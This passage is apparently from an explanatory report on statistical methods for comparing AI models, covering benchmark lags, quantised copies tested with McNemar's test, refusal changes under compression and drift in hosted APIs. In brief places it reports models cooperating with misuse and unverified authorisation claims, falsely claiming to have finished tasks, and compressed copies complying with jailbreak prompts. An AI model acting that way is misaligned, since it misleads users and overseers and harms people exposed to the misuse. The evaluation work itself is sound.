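In the July assessment, the overall capability of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, resembled that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of six months, two months shorter than DeepSeek V4's. The difference could be due to chance rather than to Chinese developers gaining on their American rivals. If Chinese releases scatter around their own trend as widely as the American ones in the example, the lags of two successive models will differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.7 months. The tests had also changed, and the July suite of 15 benchmarks no longer included the abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek V4 had done poorly. In cybersecurity alone, GLM-5.2 was similar to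 Opus 4.6, released in February, which makes the lag four months.

The prompts may have differed too. CAISI ran the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and reports that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The July mathematics figures for GPT-5.5 match those CAISI published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out, so CAISI probably did not retest GPT-5.5 with the new prompt. Part of GLM-5.2's result may therefore come from the prompt.

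### Removing models from the panel

An evaluator can measure how much a result depends on the choice of reference models by removing some of them and repeating the analysis. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, did this with nine open-weight models and four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions and resisting sycophancy over several turns. Each model answered each question 40 times. The team removed one model at a time, estimated question difficulty from the other eight, and used those estimates to place the removed model on the scale.

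The models changed very little, by at most 0.082 logits (for sycophancy), which would shift a rate of 12% by less than a percentage point. The difficulties of individual questions changed more, typically by about 0.1 logits, and by a third to half a logit or more for one question in twenty. Wang and colleagues simulated how much the difficulties would change by chance alone if the Rasch model were correct. The typical real change was 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as the simulated one.

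The relative difficulty of the questions therefore varies from one AI model to another, which violates an assumption of the Rasch model. Over the 183 to 416 questions on each scale, most of this variation cancelled out. Less of it would cancel out in a short test, and confidence intervals based on the Rasch model are likely to be too narrow.

Removing one model is also a weak test. Three of the nine models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, three to Google's Gemma and two to Mistral, so the panel usually still included a close relative of the missing model. Removing a whole family at a time would be a stronger test.

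Errors were larger for models outside the panel's range, and a record-setting release is outside it by definition. Wang and colleagues tested five models from other families with a quick procedure that picks questions to suit each model, and compared the results with estimates from the full question set. For models within the panel's range, the two differed by 0.13 to 0.24 logits on average, depending on the behaviour. For models outside it, the average difference reached 0.71 logits for sycophancy, equivalent to the gap between rates of 12% and about 22%. Few of the existing questions are close to such a model's level, so its answers provide little information for estimating that level.

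Wang and colleagues address this by generating new questions that the model gets right about half the time and having the old panel answer them too. For Falcon-H1R-7B, which refused harmful requests far more reliably than any panel member, this lowered the estimate from 3.60 to 3.28 logits, still above the top of the panel's range at 1.05.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates the capability of new models using only older models as references. The study uses questions that the strongest earlier models already answer correctly. A judge model reads two correct solutions and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. The study calibrates the judge's preferences on comparisons between seven or eight references of known capability from the previous half-year, then uses them to estimate the newer model's capability. Across 16 target models,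 the mean squared error on the capability scale was 0.26, compared with 1.37 when every target was given the references' average capability.

The researchers then used only the stronger or only the weaker models as references. Losing the stronger references did substantially more damage than losing the weaker ones, especially for targets more capable than most of the panel. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore retest the latest strong models first, since old, weak models enlarge the panel but help little in placing a new release.

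Strong references did not help when the new models were of a different kind. The reasoning models of early 2025 work through a problem at length before answering, and none of the references from late 2024 did this. In mathematics, the judge underestimated the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its error over all eight targets from that period was 3.97, worse than the 3.41 from assuming the references' average. Ho and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem when they fitted a straight line to frontier models up to September 2024. The line slightly underestimated the following year, when every model that set a new record was a reasoning model.

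*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* estimates the uncertainty of its predictions by leaving out each reference model in turn and predicting its capability from the others. It then uses the typical error as the width of a t-distribution around the prediction for the target. When the prediction is the average of eight references, this width is 1.07 times their standard deviation, almost the same as the 1.06 in Crawford and Howell's single-case test. The method is simple and also works for trend lines, but it measures errors only on models in the panel, so it cannot account for a kind of model that the panel lacks.

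### Behaviour in system cards

Behaviour usually follows no steady trend that can be extrapolated, and developers compare a new model directly with a few earlier ones. They publish the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

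Of the three questions a comparison can address, this ranking bears most directly on whether Mythos 5.1 has changed from its predecessor, because Mythos 5 is one of the references. It also shows that Mythos 5.1 is within the range of the references, but this means little with only three of them, because a model would have to be about five standard deviations from their average to count as unusual. The ranking can't show whether Mythos 5.1 is better or worse than that average, because it doesn't include the sizes of the gaps.

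Detecting a small difference takes a lot of data. If Opus 5 had misbehaved in 5% of conversations and Mythos 5.1 in 7%, an evaluator would need about 2,200 independent conversations with each model to detect the difference with 80% power. With 500 each, the evaluator would detect it only about one time in four.

Anthropic's summary also uses different reference models for different behaviours. Compared with Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 cooperates somewhat more readily with human misuse and with claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Compared with "previous models", it is less likely to ignore explicit constraints, hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. A model can improve on the average of its predecessors and still be worse than the best of them, so readers need the figures for each model to interpret a comparison with a group.

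In the card's evaluation of influence campaigns, a version of the model trained only to be helpful scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considers the result inconclusive because the evaluation appears saturated and uses simulated people as targets. In a saturated test, a more capable model can score the same as its predecessors, so an unchanged score is weak evidence of unchanged ability.

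The change an evaluator finds sometimes depends on what they count. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the model makes up factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8 but is more accurate overall. Both can be true if it declines fewer questions. For example, an old model might answer 70 questions correctly and 10 wrongly and decline 20, while a new one answers 78 correctly and 12 wrongly and declines 10. The new model is more accurate, but it also gives more wrong answers, both in total and as a share of the questions it attempts (13.3% instead of 12.5%). An evaluator who tracked only accuracy would report an improvement and miss that the new model guesses more often.

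The Opus 5 card also describes the model's behaviour as similar in emotional tone to that of previous models. Readers can judge this finding only with an equivalence bound, which is the largest difference that would still count as similar.

Commercial models used as references may be updated after launch. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives comparison figures for the latest versions of earlier models, and OpenAI warns that these may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch. Up-to-date figures suit a customer choosing between current models, but they are less suitable for measuring how behaviour has changed since the predecessor's launch, because updates to the predecessor may already have included part of that change. Publishing the launch figures as well would help, provided that OpenAI had used the same questions and the same judge both times.

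The test questions can also favour the new model. OpenAI draws one set of safety tests from challenging examples in real use. If it picked conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, a new model that was no safer overall would probably do better because it had different weaknesses. Running the earlier models again removes failures that occurred by chance in a single answer, but the tests would still overrepresent those models' lasting weaknesses. Choosing the conversations without regard to how any of the models had answered would avoid this bias.

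## Compressed copies of a model compared question by question

Most chat models that run on phones and laptops are compressed copies of the model that the developer tested. The usual method is quantisation, which stores each of the model's weights less precisely. A weight normally takes 16 bits. A 4-bit copy rounds it to one of sixteen values, which makes the model about a quarter of the size.

An evaluator who wants to know whether compression has changed a model can use the original as the only reference, so the calculation doesn't need to include the spread between models. There is no seed noise between the copy and the original, since both come from the same training run. Because the two versions mostly get the same questions right, a paired comparison also removes much of the question noise.

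### Counting only the questions that change

Suppose an evaluator gives the same 10,000 questions to a model and its compressed copy, and the original gets 70% right. The copy gets 90 questions wrong that the original got right, and gets 60 right that the original got wrong. The copy therefore has 30 fewer correct answers, which lowers its score by 0.3 percentage points.

An unpaired comparison treats the two scores as if they came from different tests. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000), or 0.65 points, so z, the difference divided by its standard error, is 0.46. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly two-thirds of the time.

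But on 9,850 of the questions the versions are both right or both wrong, and those questions contain no evidence about which version is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the other 150. If compression did no net harm, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With b questions going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 30 / √150 = 2.45

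A fair coin tossed 150 times has about a 0.9% chance of coming up heads at least 90 times. An unpaired comparison would need about 280,000 questions to give the same z-score.

The standard error of the paired difference is roughly √(f/n), where f is the share of the n questions whose results change. The minimum detectable shift is 2.8 times that.

| Share of questions that change | Minimum detectable shift, 2,000 questions | Minimum detectable shift, 10,000 questions |
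|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (the example above) | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 4% | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 9% | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 21% | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 42% (unrelated answers at 70% accuracy) | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |

The last row gives the same result as an unpaired comparison, because two models whose correct answers were unrelated would disagree on 42% of the questions.

### Real compressed models

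In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied McNemar's test to compressed copies of several Llama and Mistral models, using up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They calculated the probabilities exactly, as for coin tosses, and tested only for deterioration.

The researchers began with four null tests on Llama 3.1 8B: rerunning it, switching to different software, using one processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor. None of these should make the model worse. Yet 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, even at temperature zero, because 16-bit arithmetic introduces small rounding errors that vary with how the computer carries out the calculation. In the rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, a set of competition problems.

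The test flagged none of the four, and no p-value was below 0.56. This is only weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low, since a test with a 20% rate would raise no false alarms in four independent checks 41% of the time. Simulations give better evidence, with false alarms staying at about 5% or below in 1,000 comparisons for each number of benchmarks.

The number of flips is a poor guide to damage. One 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B lost 1,095 questions that the original answered correctly and gained 1,106 that the original got wrong. Another version kept the original weights but used 8 bits for the key-value cache, the model's working memory of the text so far. It lost 1,241 questions and gained 1,042, so its accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points (z = 4.2). About 9% of answers flipped in both cases, but only the second version was measurably less accurate than the original. A rule from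 earlier work that treats flips in 5% of answers as a sign of damage would flag both versions, while a rule that tolerates accuracy drops of up to two points would pass both.

Kübler and colleagues combine the results from several benchmarks in three ways:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all the benchmarks and treats them as one large test. In simulations it had the most power when every benchmark suffered equally.
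- The max-drop test calculates z for each benchmark and takes the largest. It compares this with the largest z in simulations where every flip is a coin toss. It works best when only one benchmark suffers.
- Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each benchmark and combines them as −2 Σ ln p, which follows a known distribution if nothing has got worse. Its power falls between that of the other two.

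The choice of test mattered for a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights. Overall, the copy lost 577 questions and gained 549, which gave a pooled p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it lost 17 and gained only 4. The max-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014, and Fisher's method gave 0.013.

Kübler and colleagues flag a copy if any of the three p-values is below 5%. This could raise the false-alarm rate as high as 15%, though the rate was lower in their simulations.

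They also report that their tests can detect a 0.3% drop in accuracy. This figure comes from Llama 3.3 70B with an 8-bit key-value cache. Of 20,282 questions, 453 changed from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right, a drop of 0.29 points. The three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. None would be significant if the evaluator divided the 5% threshold by three to allow for running three tests.

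The observed drop was 0.3 points, but the tests would not reliably detect a true drop of that size. About 4.2% of the answers flipped, so the pooled test needs a true drop of 0.36 points for 80% power. It would detect a true drop of 0.3 points about two times in three. For the 8B model with the same change, 9% of the answers flipped, and the test would detect a true drop of 0.3 points slightly less than half the time, even with 5,000 more questions.

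Evaluators can save computing time by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its answers. The result never changed on 5,604 questions. Removing these questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the flips in a 4-bit copy and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache. If the remaining flips split between losses and gains in the same proportion as before, z falls by only 5 to 7%. The shortened test would be risky for safety, though, because it would tend to omit requests that the original always refuses.

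Scores with more than two values, such as a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, need a permutation test. It randomly swaps the two versions' scores on each question many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, this gave a p-value of 0.0014 for one 8-bit copy, compared with 0.047 when the scores were first converted to pass or fail. The cut-off at 7 in Bloom's behaviour score probably discards useful information in the same way.

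### Repeated answers in a paired comparison

Wang measured how much of the noise in paired comparisons comes from the questions and how much from the models' answers. He compared all pairs of models with similar scores on many benchmarks, using millions of individual results. The variance of the difference between two models equals the question noise that remains after pairing plus the response noise.

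For two models with accuracy near p, the total was usually close to p(1 − p), half of what an unpaired comparison gives. At 70% accuracy, two typical models disagree on about 21% of questions, as in the fourth row of the table above. This rate is a standard for judging how far a compressed copy has moved from its original. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 12.6% of questions, about half the rate expected for two different models of that accuracy. Another copy, which had half the weights removed in much of the network and was then trained further, flipped on 21.0%. The expected rate was 22%, so it differed from its original almost as much as an unrelated model would.

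Response noise was usually larger than question noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, it was about a sixth of the standard error from answers for models at different points in closely related training runs.

Averaging repeated answers is therefore much more useful in a paired comparison than in an unpaired one. Wang's figures for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified give a paired standard error of 1.9 points, with question noise contributing only 0.22. The minimum detectable shift is 5.3 points with one answer per problem, and would fall to 1.8 with ten answers and 0.6 with unlimited answers. In Miller's example, by contrast, question noise kept the minimum above six points no matter how many answers each model gave.

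The gain is smaller on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. According to Wang, two models that solve about half of them must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. For 80% power, they must differ by about 15, 11, and 3 to 6 points, respectively.

An evaluator has to average the repeats for each question before running a significance test. Treating ten answers to one question as ten separate questions makes the p-value far too small, and Kübler and colleagues point out that enough repeats would make any observed drop look significant. With five answers per question, each average still contains some response noise, which looks like a real difference between questions unless the evaluator subtracts it when estimating the question noise. Wang found that failing to subtract it produced errors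 of about 70% in the estimated question variance on MATH500.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may differ for behaviours such as sycophancy.

### Refusals in compressed copies

A compressed copy that passes an accuracy test may still behave differently from the original. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of six small models and various compressed formats. In nine of them, text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. An evaluator who ran safety tests only on copies whose quality had dropped by more than two points would have approved all nine.

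*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) used paired tests to look for smaller changes in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The null test was an 8-bit copy of each model, which predicts text almost exactly as the original does. In one experiment, Kaya made each reply to a harmful request begin with eight tokens from a compliant answer, then had a judge model label the whole reply. The label differed between the original and the 8-bit copy for 3 to 10% of requests, but the overall rate of harmful replies differed by no more than 1.2 percentage points.

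The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B did change, giving harmful replies to 24.2% of the 562 requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Replies to 68 requests went from harmless to harmful and replies to 33 went the other way, so z is 3.5. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious in a different test, where it chose how to begin its own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). The original complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A one-sided test for deterioration would require deciding in advance whether more harmful replies or more refusals count as worse, so changes in behaviour usually call for a two-sided test.

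Pairing did not remove the judge's errors. When Kaya labelled a sample of the Qwen replies by hand, the estimated increase went from 6.2 points to 19.4 (95% interval 6 to 33). The judge had missed many replies that began to comply just before the length limit cut them off.

The labels also affected how much a null result could rule out. When Kaya forced the start of Llama's replies, the judge's labels showed no change, with a 90% interval of three points either way. That is within the five-point limit Kaya had set for treating two versions as equivalent. The interval from the hand labels ran from −9.1 to +10.7 points, which is too wide to support the same conclusion.

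Kaya added random errors as large as the real rounding errors to the original weights, to test whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. The random errors moved the rates by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. A change in one 4-bit copy is therefore not evidence about 4-bit copies in general, much as one training run is weak evidence about a training recipe. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar likewise found that Q4_K_M never changed the judged refusal rate by more than three points.

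### Large movements behind small gains

The same question-by-question comparison can show what changed between two releases of a model. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 points for Qwen.

Cacioli classified each question with the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error could explain:

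index = (p₂ − p₁) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the ten answers that the old and new versions got right. SEM is the standard error of measurement for one version, SD is the standard deviation of its scores across questions, and r is its reliability, which Cacioli estimated from how well one half of the answers agreed with the other. An index beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change. For both pairs of models, this means a difference of at least two answers out of ten.

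Cacioli excluded the many questions that could not show any variation because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. This left 652 questions for Qwen. Results improved on 306 of them and deteriorated on 254, so the gain of 2.8 points was the net effect of large changes in both directions. Qwen 3 did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law, so a lawyer who upgraded because of the average gain might have got worse results.

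Those 560 questions are 86% of the analysable ones but only 28% of all 2,000. The exclusion removes questions because they are stable, so the 86% doesn't describe the benchmark as a whole. Cacioli's results for Llama are inconsistent, with 591 questions changing in one count and 426 in another.

The index also overstates how many changes are reliable. It applies the same measurement error to every question, and that error is an average over the whole benchmark, including the many questions with no variation. If two identical versions of a model each answered a question ten times, and each answer had a 50% chance of being right, their numbers of correct answers would differ by two or more about 50% of the time. The index would classify all of those differences as reliable.

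Cacioli's null test randomly swaps the labels of the old and new versions, and the resulting limits match those from tossing a coin for the direction of each change. Such a test can show that improvements outnumber deteriorations, but it cannot show how many of the changes are real and how many are response noise. The largest changes are still convincing. Among Qwen's reliably changed questions, the median shift was nine answers out of ten, which response noise could hardly ever produce.

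Asking each question only once is less accurate. For Llama, a single answer at temperature zero showed no change on 42% of the questions that the index classified as changed. Of the changes it did show, 25% were classified as noise by the index. Errors in the index may explain some of this disagreement.

### What remains after pairing

Comparing two versions on the same questions controls for how hard the questions are, but not for differences in how the evaluator runs each version. The largest drop in Kübler and colleagues' study was 39 points, for a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B. They suspect a bug in the software that ran it, because the loss was much smaller when they spot-checked the copy with another program. McNemar's test correctly showed that the answers had got worse, but not whether compression or the software was responsible. Running both versions with the same software would not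 have solved this problem if the bug affected only the compressed format.

If the two versions come from separate training runs, seed noise also remains in the difference between them. Wang applied paired tests to models that differed only in their seeds. Significant differences occurred more often than the tests' stated false-alarm rate on Natural Questions and less often on HellaSwag.

Pairing also helps less when the models are less alike. According to Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper, the gain depends on the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions, just as the gain from comparing changes depends on the correlation between two rounds of testing. In the invented example, the correlation is about 0.96 and the standard error of the difference is roughly a quarter of that of a single score. At a correlation of 0.5 the two standard errors are equal, which is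 Wang's rule for typical pairs, and at a correlation of zero, pairing gains nothing.

A leaderboard that compares every model with one fixed baseline can give misleading error bars. Two versions of the same model may both differ so much from the baseline that their error bars overlap, even though comparing them directly would show that one is better.

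## Hosted models that change under the same name

An evaluator can run a compressed copy and its original side by side, because both are files. Most commercial models are available only as a service, which the evaluator queries through the provider's API, an interface for other programs. The provider can change the weights, the servers or the instructions around the model without changing its name. Often the only reference is an earlier measurement of the same service.

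### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions of each model as dated snapshots, so the team could ask all four the same questions. They used eight tasks and set the temperature low, at 0.1. The table shows results for four of the tasks, with two rows for programming.

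| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, a digit puzzle (500 questions) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Answering sensitive questions directly (100 questions) | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Writing code that runs as given (50 problems) | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
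| The same code with the surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-4 gave an opinion 97.6% of the time in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question in both months, but 27% of its opinions changed. To measure response noise, Chen and colleagues ran the survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. If nothing had changed between March and June, answers would have differed between the versions about as often as between two runs of the same version. The average of the two within-version rates is 4.9%, so about 22 of the 27 points reflect a real change. The June version was also less consistent than the March version, and with 1,506 questions the difference is too large to be chance.

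Some of the smaller changes are less certain. GPT-3.5's rise from 2% to 8% on sensitive questions is six more answers out of 100, and GPT-4's improvement from 52% to 70% on cleaned-up code is nine more problems out of 50. If the two scores in each pair are treated as independent, they differ by about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A paired comparison might settle both cases.

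### Changed habits or lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed only a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many readers inferred. A model acquires its abilities mainly in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat. Developers regularly fine-tune the model afterwards, which can bring out or suppress an ability.

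Chen and colleagues' main example was a test on prime numbers. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. They later added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's June version called almost every number composite, scoring 2.4% on the primes and 99.8% on the composites. Whether the test showed a collapse or near-perfect accuracy would therefore have depended on which kind of number it used.

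Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composites and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime". They concluded that all four versions were equally bad. But always guessing "prime" would have scored 50% on the mixed set of 1,000, where the March version scored 84%. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easy cases, so the size of the decline depends on which composites the evaluator picks.

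Much of the decline also came from the June version answering without reasoning first. Chen and colleagues had asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average answer fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. When they asked both versions for just a yes or no, the gap between them shrank from 33 points to 9. The test therefore cannot show whether the June version would have reasoned as well as the March version if it had followed the instruction to reason step by step.

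Formatting explains most of the decline in programming. The June version put its code between marks that format it for display in a chat window, and the grading software could not run code containing them. Formatting can also create an apparent gain. GPT-4's score for answering questions using a Wikipedia search rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the search software could not read the March version's replies.

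The objection is about what changed, so the evidence that something changed still stands. A company whose product ran GPT-4's code directly would have seen most of it stop working in June, regardless of the model's ability. Before making a claim about ability, an evaluator has to remove such differences, as Chen and colleagues did when they stripped the text around the code.

Without snapshots, an evaluator has to compare results from different times. *ChatLog* (2023) records ChatGPT's results month by month. Its score on the SQuAD reading test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Across the tests, scores changed mostly between March and April and between June and July, and stayed steady from April to May. This pattern suggests separate updates, since response noise would not be confined to particular months. A provider may also keep one name for successive versions. According to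 *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. None of these studies gives a minimum detectable shift.

### Testing one prompt at a time

An auditor who wants to check a service regularly faces a statistical problem. An ordinary test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if the auditor fixes the number of questions in advance and looks at the result once. Checking after every batch gives chance many opportunities to produce an alarm. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapted a method that allows the auditor to check after every prompt. For an outside auditor, it works as follows:

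1. Put a large set of prompts to the approved version of the model and store the answers.
2. Choose a false-alarm rate α, such as 5%, and a tolerance ε, the amount of change to ignore.
3. Put the next prompt to the current service. Score the old and new answers from 0 to 1 for the behaviour in question.
4. Convert each score into a number φ, using a small neural network trained only on earlier pairs of scores. Starting with a stake of 1, multiply the stake by (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε.
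5. Report a change if the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the pairs so far and return to step 3.

The calculation treats each prompt as a bet that the network can tell old scores from new ones. If nothing has changed, φ is on average the same for both, so the expected value of the stake never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in twenty, no matter how often the auditor looks. If the behaviour has changed, the network learns which scores have become more common, and the stake tends to grow. For example, if φ were 0.1 for each old score and −0.1 for each new one, with no tolerance, every prompt would multiply the stake by 1.2, and the 17th would take it past 20 and trigger the alarm.

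The tolerance shrinks every bet slightly. Richter and colleagues measure the change as the largest average difference in φ that any permitted network could produce. If that difference is no more than ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the guarantee still holds.

They tested the method on open-weight models, which they could modify. In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on harmful answers, saved ten checkpoints, and scored toxicity with Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. Even for the checkpoints closest to the original, the test detected the change in nearly 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts. The change in those checkpoints is therefore roughly the smallest that a test of that length can detect. When they compared the translation quality of Llama 3 8B and the multilingual model Aya-23-8B, nearly every run detected the difference after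 100 prompts.

The null tests compared answers from the same model with different random seeds. The new method raised one false alarm in 72 runs (24 for each of three models, with up to 4,000 prompts per run). Richter and colleagues also repeated an ordinary test after every 25 prompts, and it raised four in 72. These counts are too small to show that the methods differ, though the theory predicts that they should. Another 240 runs on the fine-tuned checkpoints produced two false alarms, which is better evidence that the new method keeps its false-alarm rate below 5%.

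The guarantee covers a single continuous test. An auditor who restarts with a stake of 1 every month has a new 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could reach 46% if the audits were independent.

Choosing the tolerance is harder than choosing the false-alarm rate, because ε has no everyday meaning. Richter and colleagues based it on changes that an auditor might consider harmless. For toxicity, they used the effect of new sampling settings on Llama 3, which gave an ε of 0.0038. At that tolerance the test still detected all five versions that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. For translation, they used the effect of adding a few worked examples to the prompt. The effect was small for the 8B model, but for Llama 3 70B the examples raised the average translation score from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance in effect treated a gain of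 about half as unimportant. The larger Aya model scored 0.123, and the test found no change beyond the tolerance in ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

Estimates of ε also depend on the amount of data. In one case study, the estimated distance between two models kept rising until the researchers ran out of prompts. An auditor who estimates the tolerance from a few hundred prompts may set it too low, and a long test may then flag the kind of change the auditor meant to allow.

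The method uses only the scores for a chosen behaviour or set of behaviours. Richter and colleagues note that it is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, where bad behaviour appears only after a rare trigger.

### Fingerprints of a service

Stability Monitor looks for any change in the answers and does not score a particular behaviour. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe how it takes a "fingerprint" of a service by sending 800 requests, with several repeats of each prompt in a fixed set. Each answer is only a few tokens long. Another model converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar answers close together. For each prompt, the software compares the old and new sets of vectors:

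energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

The last two terms subtract the response noise, as Chen and colleagues did informally with their repeated survey. If the distance between two survey answers is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ, GPT-3.5's energy distance is 2 × 0.27 − 0.028 − 0.070, or 0.44. For an unchanged model it would be close to zero.

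The software sums the distances over all the prompts and runs a permutation test on the total, pooling the old and new answers to each prompt and splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes. Every few hours the software takes another fingerprint, compares it with the first, and adds the result to the accumulated evidence. When the evidence passes a set threshold, the software records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

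Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on a model that they hosted themselves: a different model family, a newer version, different software for running the model, 8-bit compression, and a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.7. They detected each of the first four with the next fingerprint, which required 800 requests. Detecting the temperature change took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. The method can therefore detect fairly subtle changes, but most kinds were tested with only one example, so the results do not establish how reliably it detects them.

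Leshin and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate either, only that the service looked stable before each change and after it was detected. That rate matters because every comparison uses the same baseline fingerprint. If the baseline is unusual, all later fingerprints will seem to differ from it in the same way. When each comparison is a simple difference between averages, the errors in two comparisons with the same baseline have a correlation of 0.5, so a method that treated them as independent would overstate the evidence.

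On live services, the same open-weight model behaved differently depending on who hosted it. In November 2025, Kimi K2 was completely stable on the servers of its developer, Moonshot, while nearly every fingerprint from another host, DeepInfra, registered as a change. In December the software flagged a change at a third host, Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

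A host that changes at nearly every reading may be spreading requests over different machines, or its answers may vary with how many requests it processes at once. It probably isn't updating its model every few hours. Repeating questions within one session cannot reveal the variation this adds between readings. Suppose an evaluator measures sycophancy with 470 conversations per reading, for a standard error of 1.5 points, and the service's true rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two readings on different days is then 3.5 points instead of 2.1, and the minimum detectable shift is about 10 points instead of 6. More conversations on the same two days would help little. Spreading them over several days would average out the daily variation, and a null test on an unchanged service should also cover several days.

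### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Anthropic has twice described real problems that its tests did not catch. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers server faults in August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to Anthropic's products, chiefly the programming tool Claude Code. In both cases, user complaints prompted the investigation, and Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

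A test can miss a change because it lacks power, so that noise hides an effect it measures. It can also lack coverage, meaning that it does not measure what changed or does not run under the conditions in which the change appears. Anthropic does not classify the six problems this way, so the last column of the table is an inference from its descriptions.

| Problem | What stood in the way of detection | Likely failure |
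|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers (August 2025) | At first only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went astray, and evaluations did not run continuously on the live system | Power and coverage |
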